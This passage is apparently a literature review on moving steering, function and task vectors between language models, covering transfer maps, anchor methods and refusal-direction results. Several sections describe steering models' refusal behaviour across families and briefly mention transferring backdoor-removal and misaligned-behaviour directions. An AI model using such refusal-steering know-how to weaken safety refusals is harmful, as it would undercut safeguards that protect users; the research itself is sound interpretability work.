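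The choice of layers is less settled. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, mapped layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B to layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Layer 20 is about three quarters of the way through the smaller model but only halfway through the larger one. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, looked for the layer whose activations correlated best with those of the source layer, and mapped layer 20 to layer 33.

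A layer in one model may not correspond to any single layer in another. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, trained maps between 42 ordered pairs of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, some within a family and some across families. The maps reconstructed each target layer's activations from a band of neighbouring source layers, and restricting them to one source layer worsened every retrieval measure. A vector that fails to transfer between one pair of layers might therefore work between another pair, or might need information from several source layers.

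### What experimenters have moved

Most experiments with these maps have moved either steering vectors for behaviours or sparse autoencoder features. They show how well the method can work, but they don't test whether two models encode a task in the same way.

Bello and colleagues propose that if two models share a tokenizer and training data, a single affine map relates the hidden states at a layer of one to those at a layer of the other for all inputs. They reason that both models learn features from one universal set, which each model's hidden states compress. They fitted such maps on ten million tokens and used them to move steering vectors from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. In the instruction-tuned versions, a transferred direction for refusing harmful requests had about the same effect as the larger model's own, although each plotted point averages only 15 responses.

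They also moved vectors for 13 traits, such as narcissism and openness, and measured how strongly the larger model preferred one answer over another on multiple-choice questions. At each steering strength, they correlated the preferences under the transferred vector with those under the larger model's own vector. The average correlation ranged from 0.73 to 0.98 across traits.

These correlations probably overstate the transfer. They compare the same model on the same questions, so they would be exactly 1 even if neither vector had any effect. A better measure would correlate the changes each vector makes to the unsteered preferences.

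The paper's formula for moving a vector v is also Av + b, not Av. If the code follows this formula, every transferred vector includes the same constant b, whatever behaviour the vector is meant to produce. Steering with b alone would show how much the constant matters.

Chen and colleagues used three pairs of models and left out b when they moved steering vectors. They first tested their maps on whole hidden states. They ran a text through one model up to the chosen layer, translated the hidden states there, and finished the computation in the other model. The table gives the average next-token loss, where lower is better.

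| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller to larger | Larger to smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The GPT-2 result is impressive because the combined model predicts about as well as GPT-2 small, which supplied the first half of the computation. The Gemma result is much weaker. Translating from the smaller model to the larger one raised the loss from 2.36 to 3.28, which makes the correct token about two and a half times less likely on average. The combined model also predicts worse than Gemma-2-2B alone, so the translation loses information that the smaller model had or puts it in a form the larger one can't use.

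Translating a state to the other model and back can hide this loss. For Gemma-2-2B, the round trip raised the loss by less than 1%. Chen and colleagues trained the two maps to undo each other, so the return map can recover the original state even if the larger model cannot use the translated one. Only the one-way test shows whether the target model can use the translated state.

The steering vectors change the language of a model's reply. Each vector is a model's average activations on text in one language minus its average activations on the same text in English. The table shows how often Gemma-2-2B replied in the intended language when steered with its own vector or with one from Gemma-2-9B.

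| Language | Own vector | Vector from Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% |
| French | 83% | 77% |
| Dutch | 67% | 64% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% |
| Polish | 62% | 18% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% |
| Latvian | 50% | 0% |

Of the 20 languages tested, six kept more than 80% of the effect, while ten had success rates below 10% after transfer.

The results from the smaller model to the larger one are harder to interpret. The German vector again worked well (83%, against 85% for the larger model's own vector), and the Greek vector rarely worked (4%, against 87%). But for nine languages, the larger model's own vectors succeeded less than 10% of the time. The French vector from Gemma-2-9B, for example, worked on 9% of prompts in that model and on 77% after transfer to Gemma-2-2B. The vector clearly contained the necessary information, so the problem was probably in how the experiment applied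 it to the larger model. Chen and colleagues divide the success rate of a transferred vector by that of the receiving model's own vector and cap the ratio at 1, so French counts as perfect transfer from the smaller model to the larger one.

Vectors for languages that were common in the web text used to estimate language frequency tended to transfer better. This may be because the maps were fitted on the same kind of text, and regression can map a direction poorly if activations on the fitting text hardly vary along it. Vectors for following format instructions transferred poorly, and Chen and colleagues suspect a similar problem. They took these vectors from the end of prompts in a chat template, but the fitting text contained no template tokens.

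The same problem could affect task vectors, because the state at the last arrow of a prompt with ten word pairs is unlike most states the model produces on ordinary web text. Adding many kinds of lists and tables to the text used for fitting might help, as long as they don't demonstrate the tasks used in the test.

Chen and colleagues also compared structural and semantic features in GPT-2. They rewrote sentences to change the content but keep the structure, for example by turning a list of fruits into a list of animals. They classed features that were active on every version as structural and the rest as semantic. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either well or badly. Vectors for tasks that depend on the meaning of words, such as giving antonyms, might transfer just as unpredictably, but the study did not include any such vectors.

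*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) makes the largest jump in scale. It builds a direction in Qwen3-1.7B that makes the model continue its solution instead of stopping to check it, then maps this direction to larger Qwen3 models with up to 235 billion parameters. With its strength tuned for each model, the direction shortened answers to 400 mathematics questions by 30 to 35% at every size. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 percentage points.

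Vitenko built the direction with a tool that describes an activation in words and then rebuilds it from the description. In Qwen3-1.7B, the tool recovered 63% of the variance in states from web and chat text, but only 30% in states from reasoning traces, the kind of text used to derive the direction. A method can therefore produce a useful direction without reproducing whole states accurately. If the same holds for maps between models, function vectors should be easier to move than task vectors, which depend on the whole state.

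### The Linear Task Vector

Kwon and colleagues ran the most direct test within one family, starting from task demonstrations but using a different kind of vector. They designed their method, the *Linear Task Vector*, to make their discrepancy measure d small, so that the model's label probabilities with the vector match those with the demonstrations.

Minimising d directly would take many rounds of training. Kwon and colleagues instead minimise the squared distance between the hidden states in the two conditions, and they prove that d can't exceed a constant times the square root of the average squared distance. The method works as follows:

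1. Collect 256 queries from the task, without their labels.
2. For each query x, record the final layer's state at the last token in a zero-shot run, h₀(x), and in a run with the demonstrations, h₁(x).
3. Use ridge regression to find a matrix W that predicts the shift from the zero-shot state: W h₀(x) ≈ h₁(x) − h₀(x).
4. For a new query, add W h₀(x) to the zero-shot state and pass the result to the output layer.

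The table gives average accuracy in LLaMA-2-13B on eight classification datasets, with 30 demonstrations. The tasks include sorting news by topic, judging film reviews, telling subjective from objective sentences (Subj) and naming the type of answer a question calls for (TREC). The state vector, another published method, collects attention outputs at the separators between inputs and labels.

| Method | Accuracy |
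|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 59.2% |
| Function vector | 60.0% |
| Task vector | 69.4% |
| State vector | 70.2% |
| Linear Task Vector | 79.5% |
| Demonstrations in the prompt | 83.0% |

The Linear Task Vector had the highest average of the vector methods in all five models tested. In LLaMA-3.1-8B it still came first (75.5%, against 72.6% for the next best) when the other methods had the same 256 queries with labels, so its use of those queries doesn't explain its lead. But I2CL, which adds vectors at every layer, outperformed it in both LLaMA-2 models when Kwon and colleagues tuned I2CL on labelled examples as its designers intended, reaching 80.5% in LLaMA-2-13B.

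These scores are good evidence that the method reproduces the effect of demonstrations on classification, but weaker evidence that it encodes the task. A Linear Task Vector acts after the last layer, so it can only correct the probabilities of the answers, with no later layers left to carry out a procedure. The function vectors of Todd and colleagues, by contrast, lost their effect when added late in the network.

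The vector W h₀(x) also differs for every query, and only the matrix W stays fixed. When Kwon and colleagues replaced this vector with one constant vector per task in LLaMA-3.1-8B, accuracy dropped from 75.2% to 55.7%, below the zero-shot level of 63.5%. At the final layer, a constant vector can only make the same labels more likely on every query. Ordinary task vectors are constant too, but they act in the middle of the network, so later layers can combine them with the query. They reached 70.8% in the same model.

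The solution to the regression makes the role of the query clearer. For any new query, the vector equals a weighted sum of the shifts that the demonstrations caused on the 256 earlier queries:

W h₀(x) = Σ cⱼ(x) [h₁(xⱼ) − h₀(xⱼ)].

The weights cⱼ(x) depend on how the new query's zero-shot state relates to the earlier ones. If a new film review resembles earlier reviews that the demonstrations pushed towards "positive", the sum pushes it towards "positive" too. The model must represent reviews in a useful way for this to work, but it doesn't need to form any description of the task.

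Results outside classification are weaker. Kwon and colleagues had LLaMA-3.1-8B predict the value of a linear function of six variables. Their method gave a mean squared error of 5.13, compared with 3.97 for demonstrations and 5.23 for function vectors. Always answering zero would give an expected error of 6, so neither vector conveyed much about the function. On translation, summarisation and mathematics problems, the best version of the method improved on zero-shot scores but remained well below demonstrations. In mathematics, for instance, accuracy was 28.6%, compared with 22.3% zero-shot and 49.7% with demonstrations.

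### From 72 billion parameters to 7 billion

Kwon and colleagues then moved task information from Qwen-2.5-72B to Qwen-2.5-7B. They could not reuse W because the two models have different output layers and hidden states of different widths. But the models share a tokenizer, so both give a score, or *logit*, to each token in the same vocabulary. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Neural Incompatibility*, also use the shared vocabulary as common coordinates for Llama-2 models of different sizes, but they then train the smaller model.

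The regression now predicts the gap between the 72B model's logits with demonstrations, z₇₂(x), and the 7B model's zero-shot logits, z₇(x):

W h₀(x) ≈ z₇₂(x) − z₇(x),

where h₀(x) is the 7B model's zero-shot state. For a new query, the experimenter runs only the 7B model and adds W h₀(x) to its logits. The fit again used 256 unlabelled queries, but with ten demonstrations instead of 30, or 14 for DBPedia, which has 14 categories.

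| Dataset | 7B, demonstrations | 7B, own vector | 72B, demonstrations | 7B, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 83.2% | 78.5% | 88.1% | 83.2% |
| DBPedia | 83.5% | 77.2% | 95.6% | 92.7% |
| HateSpeech18 | 80.6% | 72.3% | 82.8% | 76.5% |
| MR | 92.9% | 87.6% | 93.9% | 91.4% |
| SST-2 | 95.0% | 89.0% | 96.4% | 92.4% |
| SST-5 | 46.6% | 33.2% | 46.1% | 42.5% |
| Subj | 76.0% | 66.5% | 95.8% | 90.2% |
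| TREC | 87.0% | 84.3% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Average | 80.6% | 73.6% | 84.3% | 80.0% |

Transfer raised the 7B model's average from 73.6% with its own Linear Task Vector to 80.0%, which was also the 72B model's average with its own vector. The largest gain was 23.7 percentage points on Subj, while accuracy on TREC fell by 13.2 points.

The 7B model reached 80.6% with the ten demonstrations in its prompt, slightly more than with the transferred map. The map did better than prompting on DBPedia and Subj, tied on AGNews and did worse on the other five datasets. In a separate test with 30 demonstrations, the 7B model reached 84.7%. Transfer could still be useful where prompts have to be short, since the 7B model needs no demonstrations once the map exists.

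On every dataset, the transferred map's accuracy was only 2.5 to 6.3 points below that of the 72B model with demonstrations, including on TREC, where the 72B model did worse than the smaller one.

### A shared task encoding or borrowed answers

The accuracies could mean that the larger model passed on either its answers or its specification of the task. The 7B model scored 89.7% on Subj by itself with 30 demonstrations, so it can do the task well once the task is clear, and a clearer specification from the 72B model could explain the gain. On TREC, the larger model may have inferred the task incorrectly from ten demonstrations and passed on the error.

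The form of the map favours the simpler account, that it passes on answers. Substituting the ridge solution gives the final logits for a new query as

z(x) = Σ cⱼ(x) z₇₂(xⱼ) + U r(x),

where U is the 7B model's output matrix and r(x) = h₀(x) − Σ cⱼ(x) h₀(xⱼ) is the part of its state that the weighted sum fails to reproduce. If r(x) is small, the 7B model's own prediction drops out almost entirely. The answer is then a weighted sum of the 72B model's answers to the 256 earlier queries, and the smaller model supplies only the weights. With 256 queries and 3,584 dimensions, r(x) won't be zero, so some of the smaller model's own preference may survive.

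This is close to *distillation*, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. It works here because the 7B model already represents differences such as that between subjective and objective sentences in a form that a linear map can use. The two models don't need to encode the task in the same way, because the regression uses only the 72B model's logits and none of its hidden states.

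Several further tests would help to decide between the two accounts:

1. **Compare errors query by query.** Take the queries that the 72B model gets wrong and the 7B model gets right with its own demonstrations. If the map passes on answers, the 7B model should lose many of these and often make the same mistakes as the larger model.

2. **Get the answers from somewhere else.** Fit the same regression to human labels, or to the answers of an unrelated model. If the result is as accurate, the 72B model contributed nothing beyond its answers.

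3. **Leave a category out.** Remove all queries about albums from the 256 DBPedia queries, but keep albums in the demonstrations. A description of the task would still include that category. A weighted sum of answers to other queries would rarely produce it.

4. **Move a vector that doesn't depend on the query.** Extract a function vector from the larger model, translate it with a map fitted on neutral text, and add it to a middle layer of the smaller one. The 7B model's own function vector shows how much effect is possible. A vector for another task and a random vector, both sent through the same map and scaled to the same length, show how much of the effect is specific to the task.

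5. **Ask for facts that only the target model knows.** Find countries whose capitals the source model gets wrong and the target model gets right. If a vector for "capital city" from the source makes the target name those capitals correctly, the answers must have come from the target. Such facts should be easiest to find when the vector moves from a small model to a large one, the opposite direction to the Qwen experiment.

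## Moving task representations between model families

Models from different families usually have different tokenizers, training data and designs, so moving a vector between them is a harder test of whether a task encoding is general. An experimenter who moves an antonym vector from Llama to Qwen needs to know how Qwen responds to antonym vectors extracted from Qwen itself. If those have no effect, the failure of the translated Llama vector is only weak evidence against transfer.

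### How well the recipe works in each family

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested function vectors and task vectors in up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Their 11 tasks were antonyms, past tenses, capital cities, and translation in both directions between English and four other languages. For each combination of model and task, they divided zero-shot accuracy with the vector by accuracy with five demonstrations. The table gives the share of combinations whose ratio passed each level.

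| Method | 50% of five-shot accuracy | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Every row uses the best layer for each combination. The second row also uses the best result from trying 2 to 1,024 heads and strengths from 0.5 to 64. Searching so many settings with only 50 word pairs per task probably overstates accuracy, but about a quarter of the combinations still did not reach half of five-shot accuracy.

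Function vectors did worst on translation out of English. For capital cities in one Mistral 7B model, they had no effect until the sum included 128 heads, and they kept improving up to 512, half the model's heads. A sum that large no longer isolates a few components that carry the task. Post-training, such as instruction tuning, improved results for function vectors on average but worsened them for task vectors. Nadaf also found large differences between models. Vectors moved to another template gave about 43% accuracy in base Llama and 72% in instruction-tuned Gemma.

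Da Silva and colleagues could not explain the spread. They compared the models' depth, number of heads, vocabulary size and other design choices, and found no pattern. They also suspected the second stage of pretraining that many recent models go through, but in OLMo, which has public training checkpoints, logit lens results did not differ significantly between the end of the first stage and the end of the second. Gemma 2 9B, which learned partly from a larger model's outputs, had different logit lens results from the other models, but one model is too few to establish a cause.

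They conclude that the assumptions behind these methods are flawed. The results show that the standard extraction method is unreliable, but a model might still have a usable vector that this method fails to find. Saglam and colleagues, for example, got much better results in GPT-J by learning how much weight to give each attention head.

### Why families might share an encoding

The best-known reason to expect transfer is the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in 2024. They argued that as models grow and learn from broader data, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, largely regardless of architecture or whether the data are text or images. If the hypothesis holds for tasks, two model families might encode the antonym task in the same way but in different coordinates, and a suitable map could translate between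 them.

The main criticism concerns how researchers measure convergence. They usually compare how two models arrange the same inputs, and different measures can lead to opposite conclusions. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, compared the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5-base. On a common measure called centered kernel alignment, which is 1 for identical arrangements, the trained models scored about 0.01, while copies with random weights scored about 0.81. On a second measure, based on whether each input has the same nearest neighbours in both models, the trained models scored higher, as expected, at 0.18 to 0.30 compared with about 0.05 for the random ones. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the reversal to a few very large activations that dominate the first measure.

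Similar arrangements also don't guarantee that one model can use a state from the other. Cárdenas Piepereit trained small networks to translate middle-layer states between three pairs of models. For 45 to 50% of held-out questions, the translated state was closer to the target model's own state for the same question than to its states for 19 other questions. Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted translated states into the target model while it completed the bare prompt "Answer:" and checked whether the resulting text resembled the original question more than the other 19.

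This worked in 7 of 30 trials from Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini, and never when the inserted state came from a different question. It worked in none of the 30 trials for either pair with Mistral-7B as the target, although translation into Mistral had looked just as accurate. The trials cover only ten questions, with three runs each, so success with one pair is weak evidence. The successful runs also rarely answered the question. For example, a state from a question about how many wheels a bicycle has led to text about how many legs animals have.

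### Describing a direction by anchor texts

Two models may have no axes in common, but they can read the same texts. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, use this to move a direction into a model without fitting a map between the two spaces:

1. Run every model on the same 300 short prompts, the *anchors*, which come from public benchmarks. At one layer, save the last token's state for each anchor, subtract the average over all anchors and scale the result to length 1. These states form the rows of a matrix A.
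2. In a source model, find the direction v for a behaviour. For refusal, this is the average state on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones, scaled to length 1.
3. Compute u = Av. This is a list of 300 cosine similarities, one for each anchor, and it has the same length and order in every model.
4. Average the lists from several source models to get c.
5. Run the new model on the anchors only, build its matrix B in the same way, and compute v̂ = Bᵀc.

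The last step sums the new model's anchor states, weighted by the numbers in c. Suppose the refusal direction has a similarity of 0.6 with a request for help with a burglary and −0.3 with a trivia question. The sum then includes 0.6 times the new model's state for the burglary request and −0.3 times its state for the trivia question.

The reconstruction is approximate. Even if the source and the target were the same model, the procedure would return AᵀAv instead of v. This exaggerates the directions along which the anchors differ most and removes any part of v that lies in directions along which they don't differ.

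Kim and Han tested ten "behavioural axes", including refusal, sycophancy, toxicity, sentiment and mathematics, in instruction-tuned models from five families. Among Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4, the lists for the same axis had an average cosine similarity of 0.79. Gemma-2-9B's lists had an average similarity of 0.19 with those of the other four.

They also trained a classifier on the anchor similarities of prompts in four models and used it to identify each prompt's axis in the fifth. Accuracy averaged 0.83 when the fifth model was Llama, Qwen, Mistral or Phi, and was 0.16 when it was Gemma, with chance at 0.10. The classifier may partly have recognised benchmarks instead of behaviours, since most axes had their own benchmark. Only gender bias and racial bias shared one, and the classifier often confused them. In Mistral, it correctly classified every gender bias prompt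 but only 1% of racial bias prompts.

For steering, they rebuilt directions in Mistral from the other four models. The table compares the scores without steering with those at the highest positive steering strength.

| Measure in Mistral | No steering | Rebuilt direction | Mistral's own direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, WildJailbreak | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Refusal, JailbreakBench | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
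| Refusal, XSTest | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Positive sentiment | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy on mathematics | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Kim and Han report changes in refusal of up to 46 percentage points, but this figure is the difference between the strongest positive and strongest negative steering. Compared with no steering, the largest gain was 32 points on JailbreakBench, where steering with a random direction produced a gain of 14 points. The refusal score also counts every answer that a safety classifier labels safe, even if the model didn't refuse. The results are therefore evidence of transfer, but of a smaller effect than the 46-point figure suggests.

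The mathematics result matters most for task vectors. The mathematics direction separates mathematics problems from other questions, and it matches across models better than any other axis. Adding it did not help Mistral solve problems. Accuracy fell, probably mostly because of the strength of the steering, since a random direction lowered it nearly as much. Still, a direction can mark a topic consistently across families without making a model carry out a procedure, which is what a function vector has to do.

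### A shared space that is weakest in the middle

Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, looked for a common space using only rotations. They used four transformers from four organisations (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Pythia-1.4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and OLMo-1B) and Mamba-1.4B, a state-space model, which has no attention heads and compresses earlier text into a state of fixed size. For each of 200 short texts, they averaged each model's hidden states over all tokens. They kept the 100 directions with the most variance in each model. They then rotated the five sets of points towards their average and recomputed the average, repeating these two steps until the fit stopped improving.

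A rotation preserves all distances and angles, so it can succeed only if the models already arrange the texts in similar ways. To test this, the researchers took a held-out text in one model and looked for its nearest neighbour among 32 texts in another. At the final layer, the neighbour was the same text in 91% of cases, and in 93% with a second set of texts, compared with 3% by chance. Linear maps fitted separately to each pair of models reached 82% and 85%.

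In the middle layers, from a quarter to three quarters of the way up, the rotations reached only 26 to 40% and the linear maps 56 to 67%. Task vectors act in these layers. Li and colleagues restored the most accuracy by patching middle layers in models of every size they tested, and Yan and colleagues found that the geometry of known tasks was clearest at mid-depth in nearly all of their 12 models from seven families. Agreement at the final layer is also less surprising, because all the models predict the next word there, and similar predictions could produce similar arrangements even if the models reached them in different ways.

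Averaging states across tokens may make the middle layers look worse than they are. In the middle of each transformer, two directions accounted for at least 98% of the variance. Cárdenas Piepereit found that the first token in such models can dominate an average so much that unrelated words look identical, and therefore excluded that token, whereas Gabriel and colleagues included it. A task vector comes from the last token alone, so the figures for averaged states may not apply to it.

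Accuracy in the shared space also depended on the kind of text. After fitting on ordinary prose, the researchers tested new kinds of text in groups of ten, where chance is 10%. Accuracy was 90% on commands and bare lists but only 30% on mathematical expressions. It was 81% on prose full of numbers and 24% on notation full of symbols, so the symbols lowered accuracy more than the numbers did. Tasks on letters or symbols might therefore transfer worse than tasks on words. But when the researchers added computer code and foreign languages to the fitting texts, accuracy on new texts of those kinds rose from 45% to 84%. At least some of the failures therefore came from gaps in the fitting texts rather than a lack of correspondence between the models.

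### Linear maps between families

Rotations did even worse in Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026). *Thinking in Different Spaces* mapped states from five "teacher" models to four smaller "students", in 20 pairs, 17 of them across families. At three quarters of the models' depth, ridge regression predicted 34% of the variance in the students' states on TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions) and 26% on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Rotations were less accurate than always guessing the average state.

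The researchers then took questions that the teacher had answered correctly and the student had not. They blended the translated teacher state into the student's own state:

h = (1 − α) h_student + α W h_teacher,

where W is the map and α the strength, after rescaling the translated state to the length of the student's. This corrected between 14% and 50% of the student's errors on TruthfulQA, depending on the pair, and between 8.5% and 43.3% on GSM8K.

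These figures are the best of 128 combinations of layers and strengths for each pair, and the study did not test random states of the same length. Any disturbance will change some wrong answers, and a few may become right by chance, so it is unclear how much the teacher contributed. The experiment also provides little evidence about tasks, because the teacher's state came from the same question and could already contain the answer. A map's accuracy in predicting the student's states was almost unrelated to the number of errors it corrected (r = −0.07).

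Maps fitted on one benchmark failed completely on the other. Those fitted on TruthfulQA and tested on GSM8K had an average R² of −3.83, which is worse than always guessing the mean (an R² of 0). The researchers concluded that verbal and mathematical reasoning occupy orthogonal subspaces.

A later paper with overlapping authors gives a simpler explanation. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, argue that a linear map fails wherever its fitting data did not reach. Let X contain the source model's states for the fitting texts, centred on their average. Ridge regression with penalty λ effectively multiplies a source direction δ by

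S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX

before translating it. Along a principal direction where the squared entries of X add up to s, this shrinks δ by the factor s/(s + λ). If s is nine times λ, 90% of the direction survives, and if s is a ninth of λ, only 10% does. The *coverage score* ‖δS‖/‖δ‖ measures how much of the whole direction remains. It needs no labels, and it tracked success across more than 16,000 runs.

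The study moved directions between 11 instruction-tuned models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The main measure is recovery,

R = (E_moved − E_none) / (E_own − E_none),

where E is the effect of the moved direction, of no direction, or of the target model's own. For refusal, the effect is how often the model refuses harmless requests. The table gives recovery for four kinds of fitting text.

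| Text used to fit the map | Recovery of refusal |
|---|---|
| School mathematics problems only | 2% |
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% |
| Ordinary questions, with harmful and harmless requests from other datasets | 88% |
| Ordinary questions, with requests from the same datasets as the direction | 102% |

Random directions recovered at most 1%, even when they went through the map. Sixteen harmful and 16 harmless requests were enough to reach the 102% recovery. When the fit included such requests, recovery was the same within families as between them, and Llama-3.2-1B's direction worked in Llama-3.1-70B.

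Some of that success follows from the method. A map that accurately predicts the target's states for harmful and harmless requests must also carry over the difference between their averages, which is the refusal direction. The 54% is better evidence of a shared encoding, because ordinary questions provide much less information about that difference.

For nearly all the models, these maps connected last-token states from the middle of the network, close to where task vectors act. The poor fit of rotations in the middle layers therefore does not necessarily prevent transfer. Gemma-2-9B also recovered at least 97% of its refusal effect when the fit included requests, so its poor results with anchors may reflect the anchor method more than a different way of encoding refusal.

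Whether the data used to fit a map covers a direction depends on the exact states the direction comes from. Armstrong and colleagues also moved a direction that scores candidate answers to science questions. They fitted the map on ordinary questions, including 600 from the same benchmark, but recovery was only 16% because these had no candidate answers after them. Adding unlabelled questions with candidate answers raised recovery to 88%. A map fitted on ordinary text could miss the state at the arrow in the same way.

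Other attempts have had mixed results. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, used learned maps to transfer steering vectors for refusing harmful prompts and for removing backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger. According to Armstrong and colleagues, those maps were trained on each task's own data. They also describe a 2026 study by Syed that translated a direction for misaligned behaviour across four model families, in which random directions changed behaviour about as much as the translated one.

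Agarwal (2026), in *Cross-architecture steering transfer in language models*, moved concept directions between all 20 ordered pairs of five models. According to *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), translated directions had an effect in 71.0% of cases, compared with 68.0% for the target model's own directions and 65.7% for a baseline. Each figure uses the best steering strength for the pair, and the advantage of translated directions was not statistically significant. The 71.0% is weak evidence that the concept itself transferred, because the baseline is nearly as high.

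### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have moved a vector extracted from demonstrations into a model of another family and measured accuracy on the task. Kwon and colleagues came closest by transferring from Qwen-2.5-72B to Qwen-2.5-7B, but that transfer relies on a shared vocabulary.

*A Universal Context-Reuse Layer for Cross-Model KV Sharing* (2026) describes translating a key-value cache between model families. The cache contains much more than a single vector, since it stores the information from every earlier token, at every layer, that is available to later tokens. With a cache translated from Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-7B reached 44.0% accuracy, only 1.7 percentage points less than with its own. However, the cache has room for the demonstrations themselves, so this result doesn't show that a compact encoding of the task could also be transferred between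 families.

A decisive test could combine the best features of these studies:

1. Choose about 30 tasks and several models from at least three families. Include groups of tasks with the same inputs, such as naming a country's capital, currency or language. For each target model, keep the tasks that it does well from demonstrations and that its own function vector can trigger, and report how many drop out. Da Silva and colleagues' results suggest that the number could be large.

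2. Set aside 20 of the tasks for the final test. Use the other ten to choose the layers and the strength, then fix both. Sudakov and colleagues found learned layer maps especially useful between families and between models of different depth, so the search should not assume that equal relative depths correspond.

3. Fit the map without data from the test tasks. Because the tokenizers differ, pair the two models' states at the last token of each prompt, where both have read the same text. Start with ordinary text. Then fit a second map that adds lists of random word pairs in the format of the demonstrations, which covers the state at the arrow without showing any rule. A third map can add demonstrations of the ten development tasks.

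4. Extract a function vector for each test task in the source model, translate it, and add it to zero-shot runs of the target. Compare it with a random source vector and the vectors for other tasks, all sent through the same map and scaled to the same length in the target. The other tasks' vectors are the harder control, as in the past-tense test by Shih and colleagues.

5. Compute recovery relative to the target's own function vector. If zero-shot accuracy is 5%, the target's own vector gives 65% and the translated vector gives 41%, recovery is 60%. Also report the target's accuracy with ten demonstrations and with a one-sentence instruction, since a vector could recover most of a weak effect and still be far worse than a prompt.

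6. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling tasks and models, not individual queries. Pairs that share a model are not independent, and Armstrong and colleagues found that allowing for this made their intervals two to three times as wide.

Tasks that share inputs are the most informative. If the translated vector for capitals makes the target model answer "Tokyo" for Japan and the one for currencies makes it answer "yen", the vectors must carry the difference between the tasks, because the query is the same. If both just produce some word related to Japan, little more than a topic or an answer format has transferred.

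Comparing the three maps would help explain why a transfer failed. If only the second and third work, ordinary text did not cover the states that the vectors come from. If only the third works, the models may encode tasks in corresponding ways, but a map has to be fitted on some tasks to find the correspondence. If all three fail for tasks that the target model's own vectors can trigger, the two families probably do not share a linear encoding of those tasks at the chosen layers, though a nonlinear map or a combination of several layers might connect them.
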